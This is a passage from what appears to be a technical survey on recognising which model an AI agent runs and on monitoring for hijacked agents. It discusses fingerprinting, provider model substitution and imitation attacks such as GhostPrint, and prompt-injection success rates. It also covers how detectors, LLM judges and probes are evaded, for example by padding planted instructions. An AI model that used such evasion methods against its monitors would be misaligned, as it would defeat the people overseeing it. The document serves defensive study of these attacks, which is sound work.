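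Coding agents show the same dependence. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how often ten agents took each kind of action, on a scale where 0 means identical patterns and 1 means no overlap. The same model in two harnesses differed by 0.53, slightly more than the 0.52 between generations of one model family. A model trained on another model's recorded work differed from its teacher by only 0.25. Providers often train small, cheap models this way, so a likely substitute may also be one of the hardest to notice. Oderinwale attributed single unseen task records to the right agent 85.7% of the time, but that average includes agents that are very easy to recognise because their harnesses force them through a nearly fixed sequence of steps. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness, were often confused with other agents.

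A provider or developer can also change a model's settings without replacing the model. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 records of coding tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 24 actions per task at medium reasoning effort and 43 at its highest. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, inspected its changes after the last edit in 13% of runs at low effort and 67% at the highest. A change in effort would rarely be a reason to withdraw the grant, because the model is the same, but a customer may well want to know if a provider has quietly reduced effort to save money.

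Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether agents could be recognised from only eight features, with no information about whether they succeeded. Their method used an agent's average behaviour on half of the code repositories to pick out the same combination of model, harness and settings from 111 candidates on the other half, and was right 85.1% of the time. Averages over many tasks are much steadier than data from a single session, so this doesn't show that one session would be enough. Some agents may also have worked on a different mix of tasks, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

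LIDAR accounts for the harness by keeping separate references for each one and using the same six tasks every time. This suits a company that controls its own harness, but not a code host that receives requests from thousands of customers' agents, because the host can't choose their harnesses and may not know which they use. Even for the company, a substantial harness update would probably require new enrolment runs, at a cost discussed later.

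### Recognising the product

If the aim is to recognise a product, it helps that an agent's behaviour depends on its harness. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built MARK, a system to help websites identify visiting agents, partly so that sites can stop them copying content. They tested AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and the computer-using agents of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Each agent visited the same seven pages 30 times with the same instructions. The pages contained small obstacles, such as a button that appeared only when the cursor passed over a panel, and quiz buttons whose visible text didn't match their labels in the page's code.

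MARK combines behaviour on the page, the timing of requests and two kinds of network evidence. The first is the opening message of a connection that uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. This message lists the encryption methods a program supports, in order of preference. The second is the headers sent with each web request, which describe the browser.

| Evidence | Accuracy over complete sessions |
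|---|---|
| TLS | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 82.0% |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All combined | 100% |

The network evidence couldn't reliably distinguish Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections looked almost identical. Some of it also depended on the machine rather than the agent. Chromium, the browser underlying these agents, orders its encryption methods partly by how quickly the processor can run them, so the same agent might look different on different hardware. Behaviour was more useful. For example, Skyvern filled in forms without producing any keystrokes, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button.

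MARK told AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern apart without error, although all three ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. Kang and colleagues kept the model constant because they wanted to recognise agents, not models. They did not test changing the model inside one product, so MARK's perfect score is no evidence that it would detect model substitution. MARK might help detect the use of a stolen token if the thief used a different product, but a thief could choose the same one.

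The score also depends on seeing a complete session, but a thief might need only one request to change a file. After three requests, the combined evidence gave a macro F1 of just over 0.60. Most of the useful evidence by then came from the network, because the agent had barely done anything on the page.

The test conditions were also favourable. For each prediction, the classifier had trained on 29 sessions per agent, with the same pages in the same order. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern all skipped the last page in every session, which helps identify them on this test site but might not elsewhere. Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on newer versions of the agents or on products missing from its training data. Given how much accuracy fell in the browser study when only the task changed, 100% accuracy on ordinary websites would be surprising.

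Other research supports the general finding that agent products are recognisable. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) told seven browsing agents apart from people and from each other by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. They also tested Cloudflare's bot detection on the same agents, and it caught only one. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.82 for recognising agent applications from only the traffic between user and agent, in a test where every application was already known.

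### A switch halfway through the task

These studies differ in what they recognise and in how much evidence they need for one verdict.

| Study | What it told apart | Evidence for one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 24 models, some of them neighbouring versions, in a known harness | Six test tasks in fresh sessions |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models in a known harness | One working session on a website |
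| Kang and colleagues | Six products | One session on a test website |
| Oderinwale | Ten combinations of model and harness | One finished coding task |
| Badertdinov and Golubev | 111 combinations of model, harness and settings | Averages over many finished coding tasks |

All five assume that the same model produced all the evidence behind a verdict. None tests whether a recogniser would notice a change of model partway through a task. Wang and colleagues list this as future work, including the case of an agent that sends different steps to different models. Many services already do this with a router, software that picks the cheapest model likely to manage each step. A mid-task switch can therefore be normal for the agent the developer approved.

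In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how switching models mid-task changes a coding agent's actions. The experiment used two small Qwen3 models. It stopped agents 30% or 70% of the way through a task, restored the files to their state at that point, and let either the same model or the other one continue. After a switch at the 30% point, the new model's first action differed from the original model's in 74–77% of cases. When the same model continued from that point, its first action also differed from its original one in 6% of cases for the larger model and 35% for the smaller.

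These figures show that a switch changes the agent's actions, though a monitor would have trouble detecting it. The experiment could compare each continuation with the original run, but someone monitoring a live task sees only one continuation. If the company could get a trusted copy of the approved model, it could run the copy alongside the agent and compare their next actions. With the smaller model, the first action would differ about a third of the time even without a switch, and the company would have to ignore those differences. Late switches were also less visible. After an early switch, only 3–8% of the original run's remaining actions came before the first difference, compared with 34–39% after a late one, when the new model had less left to decide.

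A new model may also pick up the old one's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between the sessions of a long task and passed on the full record of earlier work. On a shopping task, a 27-billion-weight Qwen model normally mentioned the budget and the need to check things more often than a 4-billion-weight one. After inheriting the smaller model's record, it did so almost as rarely as the smaller model. The larger model's record also influenced the smaller model. The influence was considerably weaker when the new model received only a summary of the earlier work. Choi and colleagues did not test a recogniser, but their results suggest that a switch would be hardest to detect when the agent carries over the most context, as it does mid-task.

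A monitor that watches the working session also needs time to identify the model. In the browser study, macro F1 was 0.27 after the first ten recorded events of a session, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for whole sessions. Each session was the work of a single model. If the model changed at event 300, a monitor that scored the latest 100 events would at first be scoring mostly the old model's work, just as a typing monitor does when an impostor takes over from the real user. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not train or test their classifier on stretches from the middle of a session, so it might be even less accurate there.

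LIDAR avoids the problem of inherited habits by using fresh sessions, where the model has no earlier work to imitate. A company could check the service several times in an afternoon by running the six tasks at unpredictable moments while the real task continues. But if the provider chooses a model separately for each session, the test sessions might get the approved model while the working session gets another.

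### Two copies of the same agent

Suppose two companies use the same coding agent, with the same model, harness and settings. Each copy has its own user and its own grant, and a code host needs to tell them apart. None of the studies above tested this. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that MARK would treat two agents with the same underlying system and decision process as one. As the previous section explained, more observation can't help if the copies behave identically.

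In practice, two copies rarely stay identical, because they collect different memories. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for deployed agents, locates an agent's lasting identity in this stored state rather than in the model's weights. It writes an identity into the agent's private files once, then questions the agent in 32 new conversations. This tests whether the identity persists between sessions, not whether an outsider could tell two agents apart.

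Privacy research offers a closer lead. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) investigates whether an observer can infer what an agent remembers about its user from its visible actions. The tests use invented user histories and cover memory services from Google and Amazon, among others. The comparison of those services uses at most three requests. If an agent's choices reveal its memories of its user, they could in principle also reveal whose agent it is. For example, a shopping agent that always avoids nuts probably doesn't belong to a user who orders peanut butter every week.

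An agent's memories would be an unreliable basis for access control. They change as the agent works, and two colleagues on the same project may have agents that remember nearly the same things. The code host would also have to store personal facts about every user to check them, which seems hard to justify for such weak evidence.

It is also unclear what would count as recognising the same agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, uses "thick" identification to mean deciding what separates one AI agent from another and when an agent persists over time, and finds that research has made little progress on it. Because AI agents have little physical continuity, the paper leans towards criteria like those in psychological theories of personal identity. Such criteria may suit a court deciding which agent caused some harm. But they are not enough for a code host, because two agents with the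 same dispositions can belong to different customers, and only one of the agents might have permission to write to a given repository.

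## Can one agent pass for another?

In most of those recognition tests, nobody was trying to fool the recogniser, but a provider that wants to serve a cheaper model has good reason to try. It could hide which model is acting, train the cheaper model to imitate the approved one, or serve the approved model only when it suspects a test. Hiding does little for a dishonest provider, and imitation takes some work. Switching models requires no imitation, and a customer will find it the hardest of the three to rule out.

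### Hiding the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to defeat their own browser-agent classifier by adding random pauses between an agent's actions. Accuracy fell sharply as the pauses grew, because the classifier relied heavily on timing. Retraining it on sessions with pauses recovered most of the lost accuracy, since it could use other evidence, such as how widely the agent's clicks were scattered and how often they landed on links. The step-by-step browsing procedure also stopped working after retraining. A classifier trained on both wordings reached a macro F1 of 0.89 on the original and 0.91 on the procedure. Retraining takes seconds once somebody has recorded the new sessions, and about a third of the training data was enough to approach full accuracy.

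Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR against two kinds of disguise, using six GLM and Qwen models. Provider-side instructions to suppress or change any statement of identity left LIDAR's accuracy at 100% in OpenCode and reduced it from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent. Altering the agent's final reply did not change LIDAR's accuracy in either harness. This is unsurprising, because the alteration only added a notice, removed model names and tidied the spacing, while the agent's commands and file edits stayed the same. The same alteration reduced the accuracy of Model Equality Testing (MET), an older method that compares a model's text with reference text, from 83% to 17% in OpenCode.

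Hiding a model's identity helps someone who doesn't want websites to know which model is visiting, but it is much less useful to a provider whose customer is checking which model it runs. LIDAR should report a model that resembles none of its references as unknown, and the customer can treat that as a failed check, so a substitute has to resemble the approved model specifically to pass.

### Imitating the approved model

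A provider can train one model to pass for another, at least on tests based on text. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, present an attack called GhostPrint, which adds a small trained adjustment to a weak model so that its answers resemble those of a stronger one. They tried it against MET and two other tests: LLMmap, which uses questions chosen to reveal a model's identity, and LLM-idiosyncrasies, which uses the style of answers to ordinary chat questions. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model passed as the stronger one.

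| Imitation | Test | Weak model, unaltered | Weak model with GhostPrint | Real stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | MET | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | LLMmap | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7% | 71% | 99% |
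| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | MET | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | LLMmap | 6% | 80% | 91% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | LLM-idiosyncrasies | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | MET | 43% | 60% | 97% |

On LLMmap, the altered Gemma model passed slightly more often than the model it was imitating, but it hadn't become any more capable. It solved 9% of a standard set of school-level maths problems, while the model it was imitating solved 50%.

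Using several tests together helps detect imitations. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions to pass all three tests at once. If the tests' errors were independent, those versions would pass all three between 8% and 21% of the time, and the real models between 68% and 91%. The errors may well not be independent, and a customer who required three passes would also refuse the real model fairly often. Imitating a model from another family was harder in some respects. The two imitations of this kind passed LLMmap 0% and 6% of the time, although both passed LLM-idiosyncrasies more than 95% of the time.

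Zhang and colleagues explain why a narrow test is easy to fake by analysing a single layer of a model. After the provider has made the best possible adjustment, the largest difference the auditor could still see is

σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR)

R is the difference between the strong and weak models' weights in that layer, and C represents what the auditor's classifier can detect. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the adjustment can change the layer's output. σᵣ₊₁ is the (r+1)th largest singular value, which measures what is left of the visible difference after the adjustment cancels its r largest parts. If the classifier responds to eight independent directions and the adjustment can change sixteen, nothing is left for the auditor to see. An auditor who could examine everything would still find a difference, because a small adjustment can't turn a small model into a large one. Real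 models have many layers, so the formula shows why the attack is possible but can't be used to predict how often it will succeed.

Nobody has yet reported trying GhostPrint on a coding agent, and Wang and colleagues leave targeted imitation of LIDAR's references to future work. LIDAR has only six tasks, all of them public, but it draws on many habits. In a typical correct identification, 80% of the evidence came from 25 groups of related features in OpenCode and 31 in OpenHands. An imitator would have to reproduce many of these while reacting to real test results and errors. However, the model that Oderinwale found to resemble its teacher picked up the resemblance from ordinary training on the teacher's recorded work, so a provider that set out to copy LIDAR's reference behaviour would probably get closer.

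GhostPrint's results come from small models released in 2024, the largest with 14 billion weights. The results are good evidence that a model can copy a fingerprint without having the abilities that usually go with it, but weak evidence of how well a cheap current model could imitate a leading one.

### Serving the approved model only during tests

A provider that keeps the approved model available doesn't have to imitate it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that looks for likely audit questions, answers those with the approved model and sends everything else to a cheaper one.

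The experiments covered a simpler trick, mixing in the cheaper model at random. The substitute was a 70-billion-weight Llama model, compressed by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. When it answered 20% of requests, MET raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest provider.

Running more checks can expose a provider that substitutes the model at random, but no number of checks will expose one that can recognise them and serve the expected model each time. Suppose LIDAR never made a mistake and the provider substituted the model in a random 20% of sessions. Ten checks would all miss the substitution about 11% of the time, and thirty checks about 0.1% of the time.

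Later work has made testing far cheaper without solving this problem. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study relays, which resell access to many companies' models. They ask a relay to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, and compare how often it gives each answer with how often the real model does. With five questions asked 50 times each, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they examined most closely, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

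However, fifty identical requests to pick a number are fairly easy to spot. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay may inspect requests and send suspected tests to the advertised model, in which case the audited requests no longer represent ordinary ones. Their method may still detect the substitution if the relay misses a question. Each question produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the relay were serving the right model. If four questions gave an uninformative 0.5 and the fifth gave 0.0001, the combined p-value would be 0.0005, which is still strong evidence of a difference. If the relay recognises all five questions, the answers provide no evidence of substitution. For some models, even a minor change to hidden instructions or settings can also alter the answers enough for an honest relay to fail the test.

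Tests that look like ordinary work should be harder to cheat. Zhang and colleagues tried a provider that sent the test questions it remembered to a strong model and all other questions to a weak one. The provider passed LLMmap, a test with distinctive questions, 35–70% of the time. On LLM-idiosyncrasies, a test that uses ordinary chat questions, it did no better than the weak model alone.

The company in the coding example could apply this by replacing LIDAR's small public tasks with private ones that resemble its own repairs. It would have to collect new reference runs for each task, and a task would stop being useful once the provider had seen it often enough to recognise it. Watching the working session instead gives weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a determined provider. They favour trusted hardware, although that also has a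 weakness when the provider controls the machine.

### Planting a mark in the agent's choices

Anyone can study an agent's natural habits. A behavioural watermark, by contrast, is a pattern that the agent's owner deliberately adds using a secret key. Someone with the key can later find the pattern in the record of the agent's actions. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark for developers whose agents reach customers through resellers. A reseller might pass the agent off as its own and edit the records to hide where it came from.

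Suppose an agent would run the tests with 70% probability and read another file with 30%. TRACE uses the key and the previous step to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each option, say 0.5 for running the tests and 0.9 for reading the file. It then raises each number to the power of one divided by that option's probability:

- run the tests: 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37
- read the file: 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70

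The agent takes the option with the larger result, so here it reads the file. Across many keys it would still run the tests 70% of the time, so the watermark shouldn't make the agent worse at its job. In the experiments, success rates stayed within the normal variation between runs. But the chosen options tend to have high starting numbers, and a checker with the key can recompute those numbers and detect the pattern. A decision with only one plausible option adds nothing to the watermark, because the agent would do the same thing whatever the numbers were.

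TRACE adds a second mark by inserting a redundant entry into the record after some steps, in a pattern set by another key. The two marks protect against different kinds of editing.

| Situation | Mark in the choices | Mark in the extra entries |
|---|---|---|
| One long household task, unedited | Identifies the agent 87–94% of the time | Identifies it 85–86% of the time |
| Reseller deletes 70% of the observations | Still detectable | Lost |
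| Reseller rewrites the recorded actions | Lost | Unchanged |
| Reseller deletes 70% and rewrites at least 60% | Lost | Lost |

The identification rates are for a false-positive rate of 1%. Short tasks contain too few decisions to identify the agent from one record, but when Gao and colleagues pooled ten records, they identified the agent every time using the extra entries. These entries add 11 or 12 lines to the record of each household task.

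*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes SeqWM, which uses the key and the agent's last three actions to favour some of the next available actions over others. At its usual setting, SeqWM raises the odds of the most favoured action about sevenfold relative to one it doesn't favour at all, so this watermark does change the agent's choices. An and colleagues tested three small models on three benchmarks. The p-value was 0.001 in eight of the nine combinations and 0.010, right at their threshold, in the other. Detection weakened gradually as they deleted up to half of the actions. They leave attackers who adapt to the scheme for future work.

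A watermark's value as proof depends on who plants it. A provider that plants its own mark could put the same mark on a cheaper model. If the company's harness plants it, the mark will survive a change of model, because the harness still makes the final choice. A harness watermark might expose a thief using a stolen token, since the thief's program wouldn't have the key. But a single push to the release branch contains far too few decisions to tell whether the watermark is present, and a key-bound token would have stopped the thief at the first request.

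A watermark would probably survive a hijacking, because TRACE and SeqWM both act when the agent selects an action. A planted comment changes which actions the model favours, but the same software still selects among them with the same key. The experiments with both schemes involve edited or incomplete records, not hijacked agents. If the comment makes one action almost certain, that choice will carry little or no mark, although TRACE's extra entries would continue as before. Routine steps with one obvious option also leave little or no mark in the choices, so a gap there is not a useful sign of hijacking.

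If the hijacked coding agent uploads the configuration file, the watermark will correctly attribute the upload to the developer's agent. This could help an investigator rule out a stolen token, but it is no reason to let the agent keep its permissions, because the watermark can be just as strong while the agent follows an attacker's instructions.

### What an attacker has to obtain

| Evidence | What an attacker needs to fake it | What the owner can do after a compromise |
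|---|---|---|
| Behavioural match | Access to the approved model, or a model trained to imitate it | Change the tests and enrol again |
| Watermark | The watermark key, or perhaps enough marked records to learn the pattern | Change the watermark key |
| Cryptographic signature | The signing key, or control of software that can use it | Revoke the key and issue another |

Behavioural matching doesn't rely on a secret, and a provider can study a public test for as long as it likes. A company that learns of a successful imitation can't give the approved model new behaviour. It can write new tests, but the imitator can study those too. Moving to another model would make the old imitation useless, but the company would have to replace a model that was working properly.

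A watermark depends on a secret, though perhaps a less secure one than a signing key. Gao and colleagues assume that nobody can forge their mark without the keys, but they cite earlier work in which researchers learned the hidden rules of text watermarks by querying the service. TRACE and SeqWM both favour the same choices whenever the same recent actions recur, which might help someone with many records work out the rules. Replacing a leaked watermark key protects only new records. A record with the old mark could be a forgery, so the owner would need other evidence, such as a trusted timestamp, to show that it dates from before the leak.

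A signing key is easier to replace because the developer can revoke it and give the harness a new one without changing the model, its instructions or its memory. But the new key won't help the developer find out which model the provider is running.

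## Can monitoring detect a hijacked or drifting agent?

A planted comment can hijack the coding agent without changing its model, harness or signing key, so the agent will still pass every identity check described so far. A monitor has to compare what the agent does with either the task the developer set or the agent's past behaviour. These comparisons can disagree, because an agent given an unusual task should depart from its past behaviour, and a hijacked agent may resemble its past behaviour if it sends out the configuration file with the same tools it used for legitimate work the day before.

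A hijacked agent can still finish the user's task, so checking whether the task was completed isn't enough to detect an attack. For example, the agent may repair a failing test and leak a configuration file in the same session. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of hijacking attacks, therefore scores the attack separately from the user's task.

### How often does hijacking succeed?

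In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported an early evaluation in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

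Later figures are much lower, though they measure something different. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack usually counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include every participant's failed experiments, whereas CAISI's 81% is for its best attack. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants hijacked every model at least once. The organisers have kept repeating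 the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

All these figures measure how often attacks redirect the agent, not how often a monitor detects them. But the jump from 11% to 81% is a good reason to check whether a detector's testers used attacks designed to evade it. The harmful actions in the competition also resembled the agent's real work. One coding agent, asked to fix a bug, received planted instructions to insert a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) into the same code.

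### Comparing tool calls with a baseline

A statistical baseline uses a record of which tools an agent called, in what order, with how many arguments, and how long the responses were. The developer collects records of normal sessions, and often of attacked ones too, and fits a model that gives each new session a suspicion score. This takes little compute and needs no access to the language model's internals.

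*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions. One detector used the number of calls to each tool and ten general features, such as session length. Another, a small neural network, also used the order of the calls. The first had an AUROC of 0.88, meaning an 88% chance of ranking a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The second had an AUROC of 0.94.

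Those scores look good, but hijackings are probably rare. Abbasi and colleagues calculated what would happen if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions. The table applies their detection and false alarm rates to 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked. It includes AlignmentCheck, a language model judge described in the next part.

| Detector | Test data | Hijacked sessions caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
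|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general features | AgentDrift | 15 | 188 |
| Neural network using call order | AgentDrift | 14 | 44 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 17 | 217 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 17 | 307 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 18 | 170 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 18 | 37 |

In every row, most alarms are false. The detectors scored each session only after it had finished, so "caught" means an analyst would have learned of the hijacking afterwards.

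Many of the false alarms come from legitimate variety in the agent's work. Suppose the coding agent has installed a software package in two of its last 200 sessions. A baseline that flags anything rarer than one session in 50 will flag the next installation, even if the repair requires it. The same baseline won't flag a hijacked agent that uploads a file with a command it uses every day. A baseline records what the developer has asked for so far, which is a poor guide to what they may ask for next. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes another detector of this kind, counts a user's own request as a source of anomalies if it falls outside the agent's intended scope.

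Abbasi and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. The detector using tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. False alarms increased more when the researchers hid all the tool names to simulate tools the detectors had never seen. The tool-count detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the neural network's rose from under 5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the network's rate at 7% or below, so developers can largely fix this fault.

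A baseline may also learn accidental patterns in its training data. A detector that used the full text of each session was almost perfect on AgentDrift, partly because of such patterns in the way the data was generated. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo.

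The detectors were also easy to mislead. In AgentDrift, tool responses in attacked sessions tended to be short, so the researchers added 1,200 characters of padding to each planted instruction. The detector using tool counts then caught 3% of hijacked sessions, down from 77%, and the neural network caught none, down from 68%. The researchers didn't check whether agents would still obey the padded instructions. In their other tests, attackers made no attempt to evade detection, and only one of the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed included attackers who adapted.

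### Asking a second model

A second language model can check whether each action fits the user's request. Meta's AlignmentCheck takes the request and the agent's actions so far, and outputs whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Its input includes each tool's name and arguments but not what the tool returned, so it never receives the planted comment.

This kind of judge doesn't need records of the agent's past, which may be why it worked on both of Abbasi and colleagues' benchmarks. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.93, although Meta had also evaluated it there and may have refined the judge's instructions with that benchmark in mind. Its false alarm rate was less stable, at 4% on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, so a company can't use a published rate to predict how often the judge will interrupt its own agents.

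AlignmentCheck's results come from finished sessions, but a judge can also act as a policy enforcement point and block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for the company's coding agent. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and both stages together blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

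The 0.4% false alarm rate is per action, so it can't be compared directly with AlignmentCheck's much higher rates, which are per session. AlignmentCheck flags a whole session if any action in it looks wrong. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce at least one false alarm in a third of sessions with 100 actions. Anthropic's system makes false alarms less disruptive by returning the refusal to the agent, which can try another approach. It calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

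*ScopeJudge* (2026) points out that tool outputs give a judge more information but may contain text from an attacker. Anthropic leaves them out. It also leaves out the agent's own explanations, since these might persuade the judge to approve a bad action. The judge usually doesn't need either. If the coding agent tries to post secret settings to an unknown address, that conflicts with the developer's request whatever the agent has read. But without tool outputs, the judge can't tell where the agent got a detail. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, it may have looked up the job's number or made it up.

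In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified an action as dangerous but treated a vague instruction as permission for it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly allow the agent to overwrite the project's history. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't settle what the user had authorised.

Another weakness is that the judge may not check every action. In the design Anthropic describes, the agent can edit files inside the project without the judge checking them, because developers can review those edits later. By default, the judge blocks pushes straight to the main branch and releases to customers. It might therefore stop the coding agent from publishing a backdoor even though it never checked the edit that inserted it. If a human then approves the release without reading the changes, the backdoor will reach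 customers.

People are not obviously better at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap between them and the judge is large.

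Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, look for attacks that the judge would miss. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the judge, and withheld others. The judge's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it caught about half of the withheld attacks that it had previously missed. This is closer to a test against adaptive attackers than most of the research, though Apollo's work lasted only two weeks.

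Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 hijacking attempts against agents running on Anthropic's newest models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the judge, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without it. The attacks were also tuned to an older Claude model, not to the judge. The same test provides stronger evidence about a similar automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack outside this test set got past Anthropic's judge through a chain of steps that each looked reasonable.

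### Reading the model's internal activity

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. TaskTracker, which *DriftNet* (2026) describes in a short overview of such methods, compares these numbers before and after the model reads outside text, looking for signs that its task has changed. A linear probe is simpler. It takes the hidden state h at one point and computes

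s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights learned from examples and b is a constant. If the score s exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

Both methods need access to the model while it runs. In the coding example, an outside provider hosts the model, so the provider can use these methods but the company can't. One provider, Anthropic, already runs probes on tool outputs. When a probe finds a likely planted instruction, the system adds a warning for the agent before passing on the content.

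As with baselines, probes can score well for the wrong reasons. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied six open models on AgentDojo. Probes are usually trained to separate moments just after the agent has read a planted instruction from other moments in the same attacked sessions. But the two groups also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. Seven numbers describing only position and length, with no information about the model's internal activity, gave an AUROC of 0.91–0.98.

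Kale and Vishwanath then tested each probe on the same moment of the same task with the planted text removed. The usual probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases, and flagged 98% of cases with a harmless notice in the attack's format. When the researchers added examples of both kinds to the training data, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the improved probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, or 82% in applications they had not trained on. None of the attackers tried to evade the probes.

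An agent that reads the planted instruction in the comment but carries on with its repair has done nothing wrong. If a monitor suspended it anyway, anyone able to plant text could halt the company's work. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, therefore tested five internal detectors separately on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. On a Qwen model, a probe called PIShield had an AUROC of 0.90 for failed attacks but only 0.64 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. Attention Tracker's pattern is much more useful for deciding whether an agent should keep its permissions.

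Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*. They took runs where a small model had obeyed an attack and replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average from runs where it had resisted. The replacement had little effect in the first half of the model's layers, although a probe could already detect the attack there. It made the model resist 80–90% of the time in the later layers. A probe on early layers may therefore detect the attack without showing whether the model will obey it.

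They also disguised some attacks, for example by writing them in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. Probes on early layers became less accurate, but the probe on the late layer that most influences the model's behaviour stayed accurate. These disguises were fixed, so they were an easier test than an attacker who studies the probe. Kale and Vishwanath warn that an attacker who knows about a probe can tailor the planted text so that the hidden states look harmless.

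### Backdoors that wait

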